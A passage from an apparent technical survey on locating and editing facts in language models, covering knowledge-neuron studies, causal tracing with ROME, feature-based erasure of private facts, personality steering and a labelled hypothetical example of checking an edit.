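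The neurons could also be tracking the answer. Their average activation was 0.485 on web texts that mentioned both the entity and the answer, with the answer blanked out. It was 0.019 on texts that mentioned the entity, with a random word blanked out. The entity alone therefore doesn't activate them. But the missing word was the answer only in the first kind of text, so a neuron that helps the model write an answer such as "Dublin" would show the same difference.

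Dai and colleagues also tried to erase whole relations by taking the 20 neurons that appeared most often among a relation's facts and setting their output vectors to zero. Doing this for work locations raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the missing words, by 141% on that relation and 10% on others. For citizenship, the increases were 37% and 4%. Neurons that many facts share are therefore better targets for changing a relation than for changing one fact.

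### When a probability shifts but the answer stays

A 29% reduction in the probability of the correct answer often isn't enough to change the model's answer. If "Dublin" starts at 80%, it falls to about 57% and is still the most likely answer.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) made this objection in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* with an example from grammar. They applied the same search to BERT's choice between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those", and found one neuron for the singular words and another for the plural ones. The search returned the plural neuron for every pair of plural determiner and noun. Setting that neuron to zero also lowered the probability of words such as "both" and "several", which the researchers hadn't used to find it.

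Yet editing these neurons changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the grammatical and ungrammatical word. Niu and colleagues also cite tests of knowledge-neuron edits on facts in two other models, where the edits' reliability ranged from 1.66% to 47.86%. They conclude that the neurons hold patterns of word use rather than knowledge. For example, the plural neuron also affected "scattered", which is more common before plural nouns but doesn't require them.

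The grammar result shows that a consistent localisation, even one that generalises to new words, can be a poor guide to how much control a neuron gives. It doesn't rule out every edit at these neurons, because the intervention set them to zero, which is weaker than adding a vector for the opposite word.

The method seems to transfer badly to larger models as well. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (Chen, Dejl and Toni, 2025) adapted it to multiple-choice questions on six school subjects in Llama-2-7B. The neurons it selected affected the target questions no more than unrelated questions. Many of the neurons that recur across questions help the model write option letters or common words. Checking across paraphrases can't remove these, because a neuron that helps with every question also helps with every paraphrase.

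Chen, Dejl and Toni therefore multiplied each neuron's attribution score by

log(N / (n + 1))

where N is the number of questions and n is the number for which the search selected that neuron. With 100 questions, a neuron selected for 99 of them gets a weight of 0, while a neuron selected for one gets about 3.9. They also removed the most common neurons altogether. Suppressing the remaining neurons affected the target questions 5.6 times as much as unrelated ones. The multiple-choice format probably made the original method look worse than it would on ordinary prompts, but the remedy is useful in any format: compare a fact with other facts, and not only with its own paraphrases.

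### Does the best place to edit depend on the fact?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested whether finding where a model stores a fact helps in choosing where to edit that fact. The test used whole MLP layers rather than neurons, and 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly.

The study used causal tracing to locate a fact. It added random noise to the subject of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", which lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. It then restored the original MLP outputs for one token across five neighbouring layers and measured how much of the lost probability was recovered. If the probability rose to 0.47, for instance, restoring those outputs would have recovered about 51% of the loss.

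To edit a fact, the study mainly used ROME, which changes the output weights of one MLP layer so that the layer responds to the subject with a new result. The change is a rank-one update, which means that it adds a multiple of the same vector to every neuron's output vector:

v_i → v_i + c_i u

ROME can therefore alter every neuron in the layer, so its success says little about whether any single neuron is a good target.

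The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit raised the probability of the new answer. Adding the tracing result for each fact increased this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13).

These figures are less striking than they seem, because there was little variation for tracing to explain. On average, ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible increase in probability at every layer tested except the last. The study also tested other editing methods, and tried erasing and strengthening facts. The results of these edits varied more, but tracing still explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

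The study suggests that many layers could store a given fact, though only some happen to do so. Later layers read from the residual stream, so a strong enough edit elsewhere can override what the original location contributes. This fits Wang and Veitch's finding that edits to randomly chosen attention heads often worked as well as edits to selected heads.

*Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble* (2024) reports accurate edits across many layers and in both attention and MLP blocks, although editing the MLP output weights worked best overall. According to *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026), the same layer is best for editing most facts, whatever they are about. If so, researchers could choose one layer for the whole model instead of locating each fact.

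*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words, and found that the early and middle MLP layers at the end of the subject's name were the best region according to both tracing and editing. That result is for the average fact, so tracing could still be useless for choosing between layers for a particular fact.

All of this evidence concerns facts about entities. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that such facts dominate editing research because they are easy to define and score. Location could matter either more or less for editing an operation such as addition than it does for editing a fact.

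### Erasing private facts with neurons and features

In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether features from sparse autoencoders are better targets for editing than polysemantic neurons. They invented 1,500 private facts, such as a person's social security number, wrote six questions about each, and trained Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on them. They then tried to erase the facts.

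The neuron method zeroed the whole output vector of each selected neuron. The feature method, FeatureErase, worked out how each selected feature was spread over the neurons of an MLP layer, and zeroed output weights where the feature was strong. FeatureErase therefore also edits neuron weights, using the features to choose which ones. The table gives the approximate scores that the paper reports for the two models together.

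| Measure | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to answer the original private question | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Fails to answer a rephrased private question | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Answers unrelated questions correctly | 0.7 | 0.2 |

FeatureErase also changed the models' perplexity on general text only about a third as much as the neuron method did. After the neuron method, the models could still answer about 75% of rephrased questions about the private facts but only 20% of unrelated questions. Editing neurons specific to the private facts should make the models fail more of the rephrased questions than the unrelated ones.

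The comparison strongly suggests that this neuron method is a bad way to erase facts, but it doesn't show whether neurons are bad targets in general. FeatureErase can zero part of an output vector while the neuron method removes all of it, so the size of the change may explain some of the difference in results. The models also learned these facts in a separate round of training, so they might store them differently from facts they learned earlier. Erasing is easier than editing, because any wrong answer counts as success, and Chen and colleagues say that FeatureErase can't yet replace one fact with another.

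### Personality edits that damage mathematics

It is even harder to edit a broad trait without affecting other abilities. *DPN-LE* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) begins by examining NPTI, an earlier method that makes Llama-3-8B-Instruct more or less extraverted, agreeable and so on by changing about 20,000 activations per trait. The unmodified model solved 75.4% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning. On average, strengthening a personality trait with NPTI lowered this score by 16.0 percentage points, and weakening one lowered it by 40.8. Making the model less open to experience reduced its score to 9.3%.

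Zheng and colleagues' own method, DPN-LE, changes about 1,400 neurons per trait. It compares each neuron's activations on 1,000 pairs of texts that express opposite ends of a trait, using Cohen's d, the difference between the two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. Unlike Welch's t, Cohen's d doesn't grow with the number of texts. Zheng and colleagues required a d above 0.8 or below -0.8, but between 21% and 41% of the neurons in layer 12 passed, depending on the trait, so they also required the difference in means to be in the top 0.5%. While the model runs, DPN-LE adds a multiple of that difference to each selected neuron's activation. This steers the model without changing its weights.

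DPN-LE reduced the average loss on GSM8K to 10.3 points when strengthening a trait and 5.1 when weakening one. A version that gives more weight to neurons with a larger d lost 7.1 and 5.9 points. But Zheng and colleagues ran these tests at a setting where DPN-LE's average personality score was 8.0 out of 10, below the 9.1 it reached in the main personality test and NPTI's 9.4. Some of the improvement may come from changing the personality less. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the unweighted version lowered scores slightly more than NPTI did.

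Zheng and colleagues attribute the damage to neurons that are used for both personality and general knowledge. This is plausible, but their evidence is a plot in which the activations for opposite traits partly overlap. Each point in the plot represents a text rather than a neuron, so the plot can't show that any neuron has a second function. The damage could also come from pushing many activations to unusual values at once.

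### Checking an edit to one entity

Suppose a researcher edits a set of neurons to make a model name Lyon as the capital of France, then makes similar edits for 99 other countries, starting from the original model each time. The made-up results below show how often the model gave the intended answer, in percent.

| Prompts | Example | Wanted answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target fact | "The capital of France is" | Lyon | 0 | 94 |
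| Paraphrases | "The French government sits in the city of" | Lyon | 0 | 85 |
| Same entity, other operations | "The currency of France is" | the euro | 90 | 88 |
| Same operation, other entities | "The capital of Japan is" | Tokyo | 95 | 52 |
| General ability | Mathematics problems | the correct solution | 70 | 69 |

The scores before the edit matter because an edit can't erase a fact the model couldn't already recall. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* makes the same point about measures of locality. In this example, the edits work on four of the five kinds of prompt but damage the model's recall of other capitals, so the neurons probably track the relation "capital of" rather than the capital of one country. The evidence for this is stronger if the model now gives Lyon as Japan's capital, because the edit has carried the new answer to another entity. A variety of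 wrong answers would suggest that the edit disrupted recall more generally.

If the edit fails on the target fact, the neurons may have too little influence on the answer, or other parts of the model may still supply "Paris". A stronger edit can overcome either problem, but the researcher then has to repeat the other four checks. Good scores on those checks mean little if the edit fails on the target. In *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025), removing one set of neurons preserved other knowledge best but suppressed the target less well, probably because they weren't closely tied to any particular fact.

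If an edit fails on paraphrases, the neurons' activations can help distinguish two likely causes. If the neurons are inactive on the paraphrase, the search probably found neurons that respond to the original wording. If they are active but the model still answers "Paris", other neurons are outweighing them. Paraphrase tests should include natural questions and longer answers, since *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* cites evidence that edits that work on the edited prompt can fail there.

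Some failures on reworded facts are only weak evidence against the localisation. Niu and colleagues used ROME to edit a model so that it gave Rome as the capital of Canada, but the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". In that prompt, the entity is Rome and the operation is to name the country whose capital it is. A neuron for "capital of Canada" wouldn't be expected to be active there, so the failure doesn't show that the researchers chose the wrong place for the original question.

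Suppose neurons are edited to change France's capital to Lyon. If the model then also gives Lyon as France's currency, the neurons track France. An entity cell that gives access to all the model's stored facts about France would probably cause this error. The usual tests can miss it because CounterFact, the standard dataset for editing, checks locality with the same question about similar entities. If an edit changes which country Paris is in, the test question might be which country Marseille is in. A neuron that tracked Paris could easily pass, even if editing it also changed the model's other answers about Paris.

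A drop in general ability after an edit suggests that the neurons have other functions or that the edit was too large. Repeating the edit on a matched comparison set, as in an ablation test, helps to distinguish these explanations. Interference between relations can also improve some answers, so researchers should count improvements and losses separately, because the two could cancel out in an average.

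An edit that passes all five checks is a good edit, but an edit to neurons chosen without localisation might have worked just as well. The researcher therefore needs to spend the same effort finding the best edit to the matched set, then run all five checks on that edit too. The localised neurons are a good target only if editing them gives better results across the checks.
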